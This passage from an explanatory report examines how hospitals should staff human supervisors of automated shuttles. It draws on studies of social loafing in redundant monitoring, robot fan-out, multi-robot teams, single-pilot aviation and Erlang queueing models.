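Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made that comparison in 2016, using the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, each completed 144 monitoring trials in about 48 minutes, alongside their other tasks. In each trial, the automation reported the state of a reaction chamber and its planned response. To check the report fully, a participant had to open two readings and compare them with it. The automation never made a mistake, so the researchers could count checks but not failures caught.

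The researchers introduced partners to each other, sat them side by side behind partitions and told them not to talk. They also said that only the team's result would count and that a fault found by either partner would count for both.

| | Trials fully checked, out of 144 | Share left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 22.0% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 41.3% |
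| The pair together | 125.00 | 13.2% |

People with a partner checked a quarter fewer trials than people working alone. If two people had each kept up the effort of someone working alone and skipped trials independently, the pair would have left 4.9% of trials unchecked (22.0% × 22.0%) and checked about 137. At the reduced effort, the same calculation gives 17.0% unchecked (41.3% × 41.3%) and about 119 checked. The real pairs checked 125, so the reduced effort is more than enough to explain why they fell short of 137.

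This calculation assumes that all people and all trials were alike. But some participants checked far more than others, and both partners may have skipped the same trials because they were busy with other tasks. With so few pairs (nine, if the groups were equal), chance could also have paired careful people with careless ones more often than usual, which would raise the pairs' score.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112.28 was not statistically significant. The warning is fair, but the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. Unchecked trials fell by 40%, from about 32 to 19, which would be a worthwhile gain if it held up in a larger study. The published statistics also suggest that the researchers entered each pair's score twice in this comparison. Entering it once would have left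 even less data for detecting a real difference.

The trend over time is less encouraging. People with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while people alone checked slightly more. The pairs were ahead in the first two blocks of 12 trials, but after that their lead almost disappeared except in one later block. The two groups reported similar motivation, so a manager probably couldn't detect the problem by asking Owen whether he was trying.

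### The effect of individual feedback

Cymek then tested a remedy in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). In two experiments, some participants monitored an automated system alone and others with a partner. Part of the remedy was to tell one group with partners that they would get feedback on their own performance afterwards. She told another group with partners that only the team's performance would count. This time the automation failed, so she could count the failures that participants found.

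Participants who worked in pairs and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, these pairs did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback performed much like people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

A 25% loss would almost exactly cancel Owen's contribution. If he and Ruth each catch 67.5% of events instead of 90%, together they miss 10.6%, slightly more than the 10% Ruth misses when she watches alone.

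Individual feedback is cheap compared with another salary. The result also agrees with Conte and Jacobs's study of a routine error-checking task, in which a backup system could make people more accountable or obscure who was accountable, depending on its status. People who felt more accountable worked more accurately and spent longer on the task. Professionals may be harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

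To give Owen his own feedback, the hospital has to know what he noticed, including events that Ruth dealt with first. A log of stop-button presses won't show this. He would need a way to flag a concern without stopping the shuttle, and the hospital would need enough events to judge him by, perhaps including some that it stages. It should also tell him about his false interventions, because if he hears only about the events he missed, he can improve his record by pressing the button whenever he is in doubt.

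### When another person makes the team worse

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that this could make the sites less secure for three reasons: an added part can cause a failure that brings down the rest of the system (a common-mode error), people shirk when others share their duty, and organisations that feel safer take more risks.

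For the second reason, Cymek and colleagues report that he worked through an example in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three did better than one person, but performance declined in larger teams and eventually fell below that of one person. This pattern appears if a person alone catches 90% of problems and each added colleague lowers that rate by 13.5 percentage points, which is 15% of the original 90%. A gentler assumption is that each added colleague lowers the remaining reliability by 15%.

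| People | Each person catches (fixed loss) | Team catches (fixed loss) | Team catches (gentler loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 63% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| 4 | 49.5% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 36% | 89.3% | 95.8% |

With the fixed loss, a team of five does slightly worse than one person, while with the gentler loss a team doesn't fall below one person's level until it has eleven members. The choice between these two readings of the same 15% therefore matters a lot when planning a large team, although a third person adds little under either. Cymek measured a loss nearer 25% for a second person, and how a third or fourth would have changed it is unknown.

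Critics replied in the same year. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the mechanisms and added more, but pointed out that they prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought this kind of redundancy had little to do with nuclear security and preferred to start from a risk assessment. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a guard force on Sagan's assumptions and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made extra guards counterproductive, while shirking wasted effort and made the effect of those errors worse.

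Sagan's example assumes the loss of effort. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives it from what each person stands to gain. In his model, n people watch a system independently, and if an error gets past all of them, each receives the same punishment. Each person chooses his own chance of missing an error, pᵢ, to make this total as small as possible:

e × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × B + c(pᵢ)

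Here e is the chance that there is an error to find, B is the punishment, and c(pᵢ) is the effort needed to keep the miss rate down to pᵢ. A lower miss rate takes more effort, and a perfect watch would take an infinite amount. Each person adds effort until a little more would outweigh the punishment it is likely to prevent. When a colleague joins, extra effort prevents less punishment, because the colleague would have caught some of the same errors. Everyone therefore cuts back, and each person's miss rate rises with the size of the team.

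Whether the team still gains depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises as the miss rate falls. Cheng's condition is that the slope of the cost curve must change by more than 1% when the miss rate changes by 1%:

−p × c″(p) / c′(p) > 1

In this expression c′ is the slope of the cost curve and c″ is the rate at which the slope changes.

Suppose Ruth, who misses 10% when she works alone, needs the same extra effort each time she halves her miss rate, whether from 40% to 20% or from 20% to 10%. This is the borderline case for the condition. If Owen joins her and needs the same effort as she does, each will let their miss rate rise to 31.6%, and together they will still miss 10%. Adding a third person would also leave the combined rate at 10%. If each halving instead takes twice as much effort as the one before, Ruth and Owen will each miss 21.5%, and together they will miss 4.6%. That is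 better than Ruth's 10% alone, but far short of the 1% they would reach if both kept up their solo effort.

A second person would do harm only if each halving took less effort than the one before. That seems unlikely for a job like Ruth's, where the last few events are probably the hardest to catch. The borderline case, where the hospital pays for Owen and gets no benefit, is a more realistic worry.

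Cheng's model also suggests why individual feedback works. The model assumes that people care only whether an error gets past the whole team. If Owen has to answer for every event he misses, even those Ruth catches, her presence no longer reduces what he gains by watching.

### Checking after somebody else

The experiments described so far had two people watching at the same time. In a sequential check, the second person can often see how good the first one is. *Lean back or lean in?* recounts a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

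Cymek's 2024 study of blinded and nonblinded checks tested whether hiding the first checker's verdict from the second would help. Second checkers reduced their effort when they could see the first verdict, but not when it was hidden. Both arrangements still did better than a single checker. An organisation that can't blind its second check should therefore still keep it, but blinding takes little extra effort where the work allows it. For example, when the shuttle stops and asks for advice, Owen can give his answer before the screen shows him Ruth's.

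The 2023 study used a robot as the first inspector. Participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects such as scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except for a small square that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board they uncovered. Half worked alone, and the rest received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already marked the defects. The arm moved as if it were inspecting the boards, but the researchers had prepared the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three blocks of 80 images but left out five defects in the last block.

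People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30. Both groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about 90% of the board. The people with the robot apparently moved the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it uncovered. A supervisor of remote operators therefore might not be able to tell that Owen was paying less attention from records of where he looked or how long he kept the camera view open.

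The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The analysis included only 42 people, and the reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts a difference only in the expected direction. The researchers had predicted that direction, but a two-sided test would give about .06. The cause is also uncertain. Participants had just seen the robot mark 72 defects without a mistake, which could have caused ordinary automation complacency with no social element. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people who filled gift bags with cotton balls worked equally well alone, with a human partner and with a robot.

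The robot was still a useful partner despite the lost attention. It marked 91 of the 96 defects. If its human partner left those marks alone and found 3.3 of the other five, the two together found about 98%, compared with 80% for people working alone. Slackening does less harm when the first checker is this good, but it matters most for the defects that the first checker misses, which the second checker is there to find.

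### How far the laboratory carries over

Most of these participants were students who did an unfamiliar task for an hour or two, next to a partner they could not talk to. Professional crews train together, know the consequences of a miss and can ask each other what they have checked.

The ban on talking probably mattered a good deal in the 2016 experiment. Two people who each check 84.56 trials make about 169 checks between them, enough to cover all 144 trials. The pairs left 19 trials unchecked because both partners checked the same trial about 44 times. If they had been able to divide the trials, they could have covered them all even at their reduced effort, but only one person would have checked each trial, so they would have been sharing the work without backing each other up. Ruth and Owen would do something similar if she took the front cameras and he took the rear.

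People may also work more diligently in the laboratory than they would on the job, because they know somebody is observing them and the session ends before they grow used to the work. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports that the researchers behind the robot experiment expect a much greater loss of motivation in long shifts of routine work with little feedback, a description that fits a control room fairly well. Cymek adds that they need to test their assumptions in real workplaces, with skilled workers. Until someone does, a loss of about a quarter is a reasonable figure for the hospital to try in its calculations, but too uncertain to rely on.

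A more basic objection is that the experiments measure only one of Owen's four purposes. They count what the second person notices or checks. Nobody in them fell ill or left the desk, and nobody could hand work to a partner when it piled up. A backup who adds little to monitoring might still be useful in such situations.

### What airlines would lose with one pilot at the controls

Aviation researchers have studied this question closely because aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, so that long flights could carry fewer pilots. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls this extended minimum-crew operations and requires it to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed for the agency whether it could meet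 that requirement. They and their colleagues reviewed the literature, surveyed pilots, interviewed people in the industry, worked through the situations a lone pilot might face, and ran two flight-simulator experiments in which one pilot flew alone for up to 150 minutes.

A second pilot is hard to replace when it comes to detecting incapacity. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that can detect every form of incapacity, and none as accurate as a colleague. A colleague can notice sweating, a change of skin colour or an illogical input, and can ask about it. A cabin crew member who looks in every 15 minutes would often be too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

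Fatigue is the more common problem. Pilots in the survey mentioned it more often than any other form of impairment. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping pilot is a slow standby backup. Sleep inertia can impair people's thinking for up to 35 minutes after they wake. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeper would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, partly because the returning pilot had not been following the flight for so long.

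Pilots alone in the cockpit had a comfortable workload in normal flight, but it could become high during a complicated system failure. Pilots who expected trouble and woke their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited. In one simulated medical emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

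Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wants further research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead. The researchers' conclusion is a judgement about the burden of proof. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, and much of the assessment rests on reasoning about what could go wrong. The researchers did measure crews' responses to an engine fire and found no difference after an interrupted rest, but the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part.

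The wrong-airport case still helps balance the laboratory studies. The returning pilot had not been watching, so loafing could not have affected him. He helped because the crew had a set method for working through a decision together and enough time to use it. The hospital can use the same arrangement when a shuttle has stopped and is waiting for instructions.

Having a backup in case the operator is incapacitated matters less to the hospital than to an airline, because somebody has to land an airliner, whereas a slow shuttle can stop by itself if Ruth fails to answer a prompt from the control system. The hospital would then need Owen mainly to get the passengers moving again. He could do that from another desk, while assigned other work, as long as somebody could reach him.

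## Limiting what one supervisor has to watch

A backup who waits for a call can do other work in the meantime, but a supervisor who watches continuously has less attention for each shuttle as more are added. Suppose the hospital now runs twelve shuttles, with six supervisors on each shift. With one watcher per shuttle, each supervisor watches two shuttles. Requiring two watchers per shuttle without hiring anyone would raise that to four.

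When R people cover N assets and each asset has c watchers:

assets per person = c × N / R

This is the same calculation used for the hospital's duty table, applied to watching. R should include only the people watching at that moment. If one of the six is on a break and another is talking to a passenger, the other four must each watch six shuttles to maintain double cover.

### A second watcher with no extra staff

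Under double cover, two people watch each shuttle, but each looks at it half as often. Whether this is an improvement depends mostly on how long a problem stays visible.

Suppose a supervisor looks at each shuttle in turn for 5 seconds. A supervisor with two shuttles returns to each every 10 seconds, and one with four returns every 20 seconds. Suppose also that supervisors can catch a problem only if they start looking at that shuttle while the problem is visible, and that they recognise 90% of the problems they look at.

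If a problem lasts 15 seconds, a single watcher always looks in time and catches 90%. Under double cover, each watcher has a 75% chance of looking in time (15 seconds out of 20) and so catches 67.5%. Together they catch 1 − (0.325 × 0.325), or about 89%, slightly less than the single watcher's 90%. If the problem lasts 20 seconds, both watchers always look in time, and together they catch 99%.

| Problem stays visible for | One watcher, looking every 10 s | Two watchers, each looking every 20 s | Two watchers, taking turns 10 s apart |
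|---|---|---|---|
| 6.75 s (the moved cones) | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| 10 s | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 15 s | 90% | 89% | 94.5% |
| 20 s | 90% | 99% | 99% |

With the same staff, each shuttle gets one look every 10 seconds on average under either arrangement. Double cover does worse on short problems because two people who scan independently sometimes look at the same shuttle at nearly the same moment, then both leave it alone for a long stretch. In the last column, their looks are kept 10 seconds apart, which removes the loss. A display could do this by leading each person through the shuttles in a fixed order.

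The gain on long problems depends on the example's assumption that a watcher who fails to recognise a problem at first will fail again at the next look. If each look instead had an independent 90% chance of success, one watcher would also catch 99% of the 20-second problems, and double cover would gain nothing. So the second watcher helps with long problems only if he can recognise some that the first can't.

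The 99% figure also depends on the two watchers failing independently. Under the nuclear industry's equations, moderate dependence lowers it to 97.7% and high dependence to 94.5%. If each person slackens by a quarter, as Cymek's participants did, it falls to 89%, which is worse than the hospital would have done with single cover.

Switching between shuttles also takes time. If reorienting adds one second per shuttle, supervisors catch 94% of 20-second problems and 81% of 15-second ones with double cover, but still catch 90% of both with single cover. All these figures apply only if nobody stops scanning to deal with a problem.

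None of this helps much with the moved cones. Even the 61% is too high, because someone who first looks at the shuttle six seconds after it starts following the cones has less than a second left to stop it. For a problem that brief, the hospital needs one person per shuttle, a slower shuttle, or a shuttle that can detect the problem itself.

### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how a robot's performance declines once nobody is attending to it. Its neglect time is how long it can go before performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Its interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The fan-out is then:

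fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a shuttle can run for four minutes before it needs Ruth's help, which takes her one minute. The fan-out is 4 / 1 + 1, or five shuttles. While one shuttle runs by itself for four minutes, she can spend a minute helping each of the other four.

A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next place where it gets stuck, but it also gets less done. They also imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but take so long to instruct that the operator gains nothing.

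They divide the interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. They think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. It also takes longer with more robots, because the operator has more to remember and tell apart. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drones, describes the same difficulty in current control stations, where separate camera feeds, data panels and maps make it hard to keep a coherent picture of the whole fleet.

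A fan-out measured with one robot can therefore be far too high. Suppose Ruth needs 10 seconds per shuttle to work out what is going on, then 30 seconds to fix the problem. With one shuttle, an interaction takes 40 seconds, and the formula gives a fan-out of seven (240 / 40 + 1). But with seven shuttles, each interaction would take 100 seconds. She can run only four, because with five each interaction would take 80 seconds and the formula would give four (240 / 80 + 1).

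Waiting lowers the fan-out further. A shuttle may need Ruth while she is busy with another, or she may have lost track of it and not realise that it needs her. Mary Cummings and colleagues extended the fan-out model to include waiting time. One simple way is to add the average wait to the interaction time. In the original example, a 20-second wait reduces the fan-out from five to four (240 / 80 + 1). In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz assessed whether one person could control several vehicles, and likewise treated the time to understand a vehicle's situation separately from the time to intervene.

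The formula also assumes that the robots work independently. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, explain that each independent robot adds only its own share to an operator's work, while robots that depend on each other can add far more. When two robots push a box, moving one corner requires the operator to correct the other robot, and then the first again. Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, cite an experiment in which coordinating two box-pushing robots took up all of an operator's attention. The hospital's shuttles are usually independent, but not when two meet in a narrow lane.

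In slides for the conference ICAART (2016), Sycara calls fan-out an upper bound with many practical limits. Sycara and Lewis cite human data in which performance per robot declined smoothly as the team grew, with no sudden drop at the fan-out limit. An operator who is short of time gives each robot a little less attention, and each robot does a little worse. A manager who waits for an obvious breakdown before limiting the number of shuttles per person could therefore wait a long time while every shuttle gets poorer supervision.

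### Running alone is not the same as being safe to ignore

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* instead relates fan-out to a robot's activity time, which is how long the robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. The difference matters a great deal for a shuttle, which may drive for two hours without an instruction. If Ruth takes a minute to give each instruction, a fan-out based on activity time would be 121. But she can't ignore the shuttle for two hours if it can follow a line of cones into traffic without asking for help.

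For that error, the time she can safely look away is closer to 6.75 seconds. With 5-second looks, the formula gives a fan-out of 6.75 / 5 + 1, or about 2.4. Even with two shuttles, if one began to follow the cones just as she looked away, she would return to it with only 1.75 seconds left to understand the scene and press the button.

Before the hospital uses a study's fan-out figure, it should check whether the vehicles in that study reported their own problems. A supervisor who only answers requests can look after many more shuttles than one who has to find errors the software hasn't detected.

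### Assigned robots and shared robots

Most experiments on pairs who supervise many robots come from researchers in Pittsburgh. In their simulated rescue task, 24 robots search an office building full of obstacles while two people watch the camera views and mark victims on a map. Either each person supervises 12 robots, or the pair share all 24. Sharing doubles what each person has to watch, according to the staffing formula.

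In the version described by Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, people steered the robots by setting points for them to drive to. Earlier tests had found that 12 robots were already at or beyond the limit of what one person could handle. Pairs in which each person had their own robots searched slightly more of the building than pairs who shared them, but did not find more victims.

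The researchers then let some of the robots plan their own routes. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) called the effects of team organisation equivocal, while *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010) reported that they favoured pairs who shared authority over the robots. The two papers appear to analyse the same study. The favourable result comes from comparing pairs who all shared authority but chose different ways to divide the work.

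In that comparison, Wang, Lewis and Chien had thirty pairs share the 24 robots for 25 minutes. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, twelve split them into two groups, and seven did some of each. Joint pairs found more victims than split pairs and marked their positions more accurately, but they also missed more of the victims that appeared on camera. The researchers had expected joint control to help because a second observer with somewhat different judgement may notice what the first misses.

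Much of this pattern could come from differences between the pairs' robots. Eight of the eleven joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, while nine of the twelve split pairs had to steer theirs. Self-planning robots kept moving and passed more victims, so pairs who had them found more victims on average (15.9 against 12.3) but also missed more appearances on camera (69.7 against 43.1). An analysis that accounted for the robots' navigation still found an effect of team organisation on victims found per square metre, but it was barely significant (p = .042). The pairs had also chosen their own methods, so more capable pairs may have preferred joint control.

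Nearly half the marks that pairs who shared robots placed on the map led to deletions, compared with about 16% for people with their own robots. Wang and colleagues describe this as confusion in marking.

Gao, Cummings and Solovey ran a cleaner comparison with the same simulation in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Each of 24 pairs supervised 24 robots that planned their own routes, in three 25-minute sessions. Some pairs shared all the robots, and in the others each person took 12. The two arrangements didn't differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or errors. People who shared rated their workload lower, and the member of each pair with the higher workload benefited most. They also talked more, for about 178 seconds per session compared with 53.

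Gao and colleagues take the lower workload as evidence that partners backed each other up. That is plausible. The gap between the two partners' scores was also wider when they shared, which would happen if the stronger partner took on more. But the published statistics appear to treat each person's three sessions as coming from three different people, so the workload result (p = .042) is weaker than it looks.

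In the scanning example, double cover with the same staff gives each shuttle no more looks than before, which may be why sharing robots found no more victims. Some sharing pairs also avoided double cover by agreeing at the start who would take which robots, by number or by location, and changing the plan when one of them got busy. That arrangement seems sensible for the hospital. Each supervisor watches two shuttles and can see the neighbour's two, but looks at them only when asked.

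To explore when backing up is worthwhile, Gao and colleagues built a computer simulation that matched their experiment's results. They found that sharing robots balanced the work better when one group of robots found most of the victims or when one operator was slow. In one test, they made the second operator take up to six times as long over each task. That operator was busy for about three times as long as the partner when they had separate robots, but only about one and a half times as long when they shared them. If the work arrived evenly and one operator was lazy, separate robots balanced it better, because the lazy operator couldn't leave work for the partner.

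### The cost of switching

The same experiment tested whether prompts could help people switch between robots. In some sessions, the display beeped and suggested another robot once a person had spent more than 30 seconds on one. In others, it also switched them to a randomly chosen robot five seconds later. Among pairs with separate robots, the average time to mark a victim after it appeared on camera was 103 seconds without a prompt, 88 seconds with the suggestion, and 129 seconds with the forced switch. Neither kind of prompt changed how many victims people found. Gao and colleagues suggest that the forced switch interrupted work in progress, and that people then needed time to understand the new robot's situation.

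Automation can make that recovery slower. In Wang and colleagues' study, people who steered the robots themselves took about 19 seconds to mark a victim after selecting a robot, while people whose robots planned their own routes took 31 seconds. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) also concluded that automatic route planning improved the results but may have weakened people's awareness of the situation. A shuttle's supervisor is always in the same position as the people whose robots planned their own routes, because she didn't choose the shuttle's route.

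Choosing where to look next adds to a supervisor's workload. Sycara and Lewis report that telling operators which robots were in difficulty improved performance, but showing only one request at a time, in order of arrival, worked less well than showing the whole list. In a later experiment, people who saw the whole list missed more victims than people who saw one request at a time. Putting the quickest repair first combined the advantages of both displays. So at the hospital, a list of troubled shuttles can itself distract Ruth from watching the others.

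### Recent experiments with road vehicles

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested how many automated vehicles one person could guide through roadworks at once. Each of 23 participants handled one, two, three and four simultaneous requests, with 120 seconds to resolve them. They used three kinds of control: choosing a route the system suggested, clicking a series of points, or drawing the route with the mouse.

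Workload on a standard 20-point questionnaire rose steadily with the number of vehicles, and the method of control mattered almost as much:

| Vehicles at once | Workload | | Method of control | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.50 | | Choosing a suggested route | 6.06 |
| Two | 7.77 | | Clicking points | 7.95 |
| Three | 8.85 | | Drawing the route | 9.74 |
| Four | 9.54 | | | |

People left more requests unresolved as the number of vehicles rose, and by far the most when they had four vehicles and had to draw the routes. Requests also waited longer for attention. The vehicles' total distance from the middle of their lanes, one measure of steering, rose from 168 with one vehicle to 686 with four, but the distance per vehicle hardly changed (168 against 171). A second steering measure, averaged over the vehicles, rose from 100 to 125. Adding vehicles seems to have slowed the service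 more than it reduced the quality of each route.

Colley and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 28 with no experience of remote operation, and the simulation had no video delay. Every vehicle requested help, and all the requests in a trial arrived together. The experiment therefore shows what happens at a peak, when four shuttles need Ruth's help at once, but not how well she would watch four shuttles that requested none.

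In an experiment at Coventry University, 24 people monitored simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles for 15 minutes each. Their only task was to identify vehicles that might need help and pass them to a separate operator. The researchers concluded that five vehicles are enough to keep the work efficient without overwhelming the person watching.

Five shuttles per watcher is a useful starting point for a trial, but a poor basis for a staffing rule. Each session ended well before the half-hour mark at which the accuracy of Mackworth's participants fell. The number also excludes the time somebody needs to deal with vehicles after the watcher passes them on. And it can't be right for every kind of problem, because a watcher who looks at five shuttles for 5 seconds each returns to each one every 25 seconds, and so would begin a look during the 6.75 seconds of the moved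 cones only 27% of the time.

### Too little to do

Reducing the number of shuttles per person also causes problems. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control* (2019) describes a trade-off between controlling robots in detail, which raises workload and stress, and giving them only high-level goals, which often leads to boredom and poorer awareness of what the robots are doing. An operator who has lost that awareness is slow to take over when something goes wrong.

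In a study led by Newcastle University (2024), remote drivers oversaw a self-driving vehicle, and the researchers gave some of them a reading task to distract them. When the vehicle needed them, reading delayed their reactions by 5.3 seconds on average and their decisions by 4.2 seconds. A 5.3-second delay would use up most of the 6.75 seconds that Ruth has to stop the shuttle. She would have no official reading task, but she may well find something to read with two quiet screens and six hours to go.

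A light load can also increase false interventions. In the Coventry experiment, some people intervened too often when they had only three vehicles to watch. The university suggests that the task wasn't challenging enough and may have made them over-alert. They may also have had time to look longer at each vehicle and notice more things that seemed odd.

Better information from the vehicle may help. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) reports that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions. Its explanation is that people feel an urge to act, and the alert reassured operators that doing nothing could be the right response. The danger is that a vehicle may give this reassurance when it is wrong. The shuttle in the cones, for example, would have reported that all was well. Coventry's participants also found too many messages distracting.

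Adding shuttles does not reliably relieve boredom, because four uneventful screens may be as dull as two until several need attention at once. The hospital could instead give Ruth small tasks that keep her watching the shuttles she already has, such as confirming each departure or reporting changes along the route.

Another approach is to use a sense other than sight. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people monitor automated ground and air vehicles for hazards. Touch-based cues, alone or combined with visual ones, improved self-rated awareness compared with visual cues alone and did not increase self-rated workload. These questionnaire results don't establish that people with touch cues caught more hazards.

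## Sizing a shared team of remote supervisors

Supervisors who help only when a vehicle requests it can share a whole fleet, because few vehicles need help at any one moment. At the hospital, this arrangement works only for problems that the shuttles detect themselves, which excludes the moved cones. The size of the team then depends on how often requests arrive, how long each one takes, and what happens to a request when every supervisor is busy.

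Suppose, again with invented figures, that a second hospital nearby also runs twelve shuttles, and each fleet sends 60 requests an hour that take an average of two minutes each. The arrival rate times the mean handling time gives the offered load, which is the average number of requests that would be in progress if a supervisor were always free. For each hospital that is 60 × 2 / 60, or 2. Two people could do all the work only if every request arrived just as another one ended.

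### When a request finds nobody free

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang solved this problem for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. His loss formula covers requests that arrive independently and can't wait. With k people and an offered load of a:

unserved share = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Here k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Each term in the second bracket is proportional to the time the team spends with a particular number of people busy. For four people and a load of 2, the terms for zero to four busy people are 1, 2, 2, 1.33 and 0.67.

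During one average handling time, two new requests arrive and each busy person finishes one. Two busy people therefore finish requests as fast as new ones arrive, so the team spends as much time with two people busy as with one. Four busy people finish requests twice as fast as new ones arrive, so the team spends half as much time with four busy as with three. If the time with nobody busy counts as 1, the times with zero through four people busy are 1, 2, 2, 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to 7. All four people are therefore busy for 0.67 / 7, or 9.5%, of the time, and a request that arrives at random has the same chance of finding nobody free.

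If the two hospitals pool their supervisors, any free member of the eight-person team can answer any vehicle. At a load of 4, the team leaves only 3.0% of requests unserved. With separate teams, a request could go unserved at one hospital while a supervisor sat idle at the other.

Handling time has to include everything that keeps a supervisor from taking the next request. If each supervisor spends another minute writing notes after each request, the load rises from 4 to 6, and a team of eight leaves 12.2% of requests unserved. *Queues with Rechargeable Servers* (2026), which models drone delivery, treats recovery after each job similarly and mentions medical staff as another example. A supervisor who has just dealt with a near-collision may need longer than a minute.

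### Fixed pairs need a much larger team

Pairing supervisors halves the number of requests the team can take at once. Suppose each person misses 10% of the requests they handle, and an unserved request also counts as a miss. Eight people working alone leave 3.0% of requests unserved and miss 10% of the rest, for a total miss rate of 12.7%. Four pairs leave 31.1% unserved, so their total miss rate is 31.8% even if partners fail independently and miss only 1% of the requests they handle together.

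| People on duty, load of 4 | Misses, working singly | Misses in pairs, independent | Misses in pairs, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.7% | 31.8% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 20.7% | 24.3% |
| 12 | 10.1% | 12.6% | 16.6% |
| 14 | 10.0% | 7.2% | 11.4% |
| 16 | 10.0% | 4.0% | 8.4% |

Adding people can't bring the failure rate of a team of singles below 10%, because each person makes errors at that rate. Pairs do worse in small teams, but their failure rate can fall to 1%, or to 5.5% under high dependence. They do better than singles once they leave fewer than about 9.1% of requests unserved, or 4.8% under high dependence. Seven pairs leave 6.3% unserved and eight leave 3.0%, so pairs become the better choice at 14 people, or 16 under high dependence. Those teams are at least three and a half times the offered load, which many managers would call overstaffing.

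If partners slacken by a quarter, as they did in Cymek's study, the loss cancels what the second person adds, and pairs do not outperform single supervisors at any team size.

The table also assumes that a pair takes no longer than one person. If both partners have to finish before the shuttle moves, each request takes as long as the slower of the two. If their times are independent and exponentially distributed, as queueing models usually assume, the average request takes 50% longer. This raises the load to 6 and moves the crossover from 14 people to 18.

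A manager with only eight people has a better option than fixed pairs. Each person takes requests alone, and anyone who is free joins a colleague until a new request comes in, so no vehicle goes unanswered because two supervisors are handling another. On the same assumptions, about 65% of requests would have a second person present when the first one decides. The team would miss 7.1% of all requests, or 9.9% under high dependence, compared with 12.7% for supervisors who always work alone. These figures are optimistic because they count help from a colleague who joined even two seconds before the decision and would hardly have understood the scene.

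### A day of merging traffic in California

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, applied the loss formula to automated vehicles merging onto a highway. A merging vehicle can't wait in a queue for a supervisor because the danger is immediate. They assumed 15 to 60 seconds for each merge, including the time for a supervisor to understand the scene and take control.

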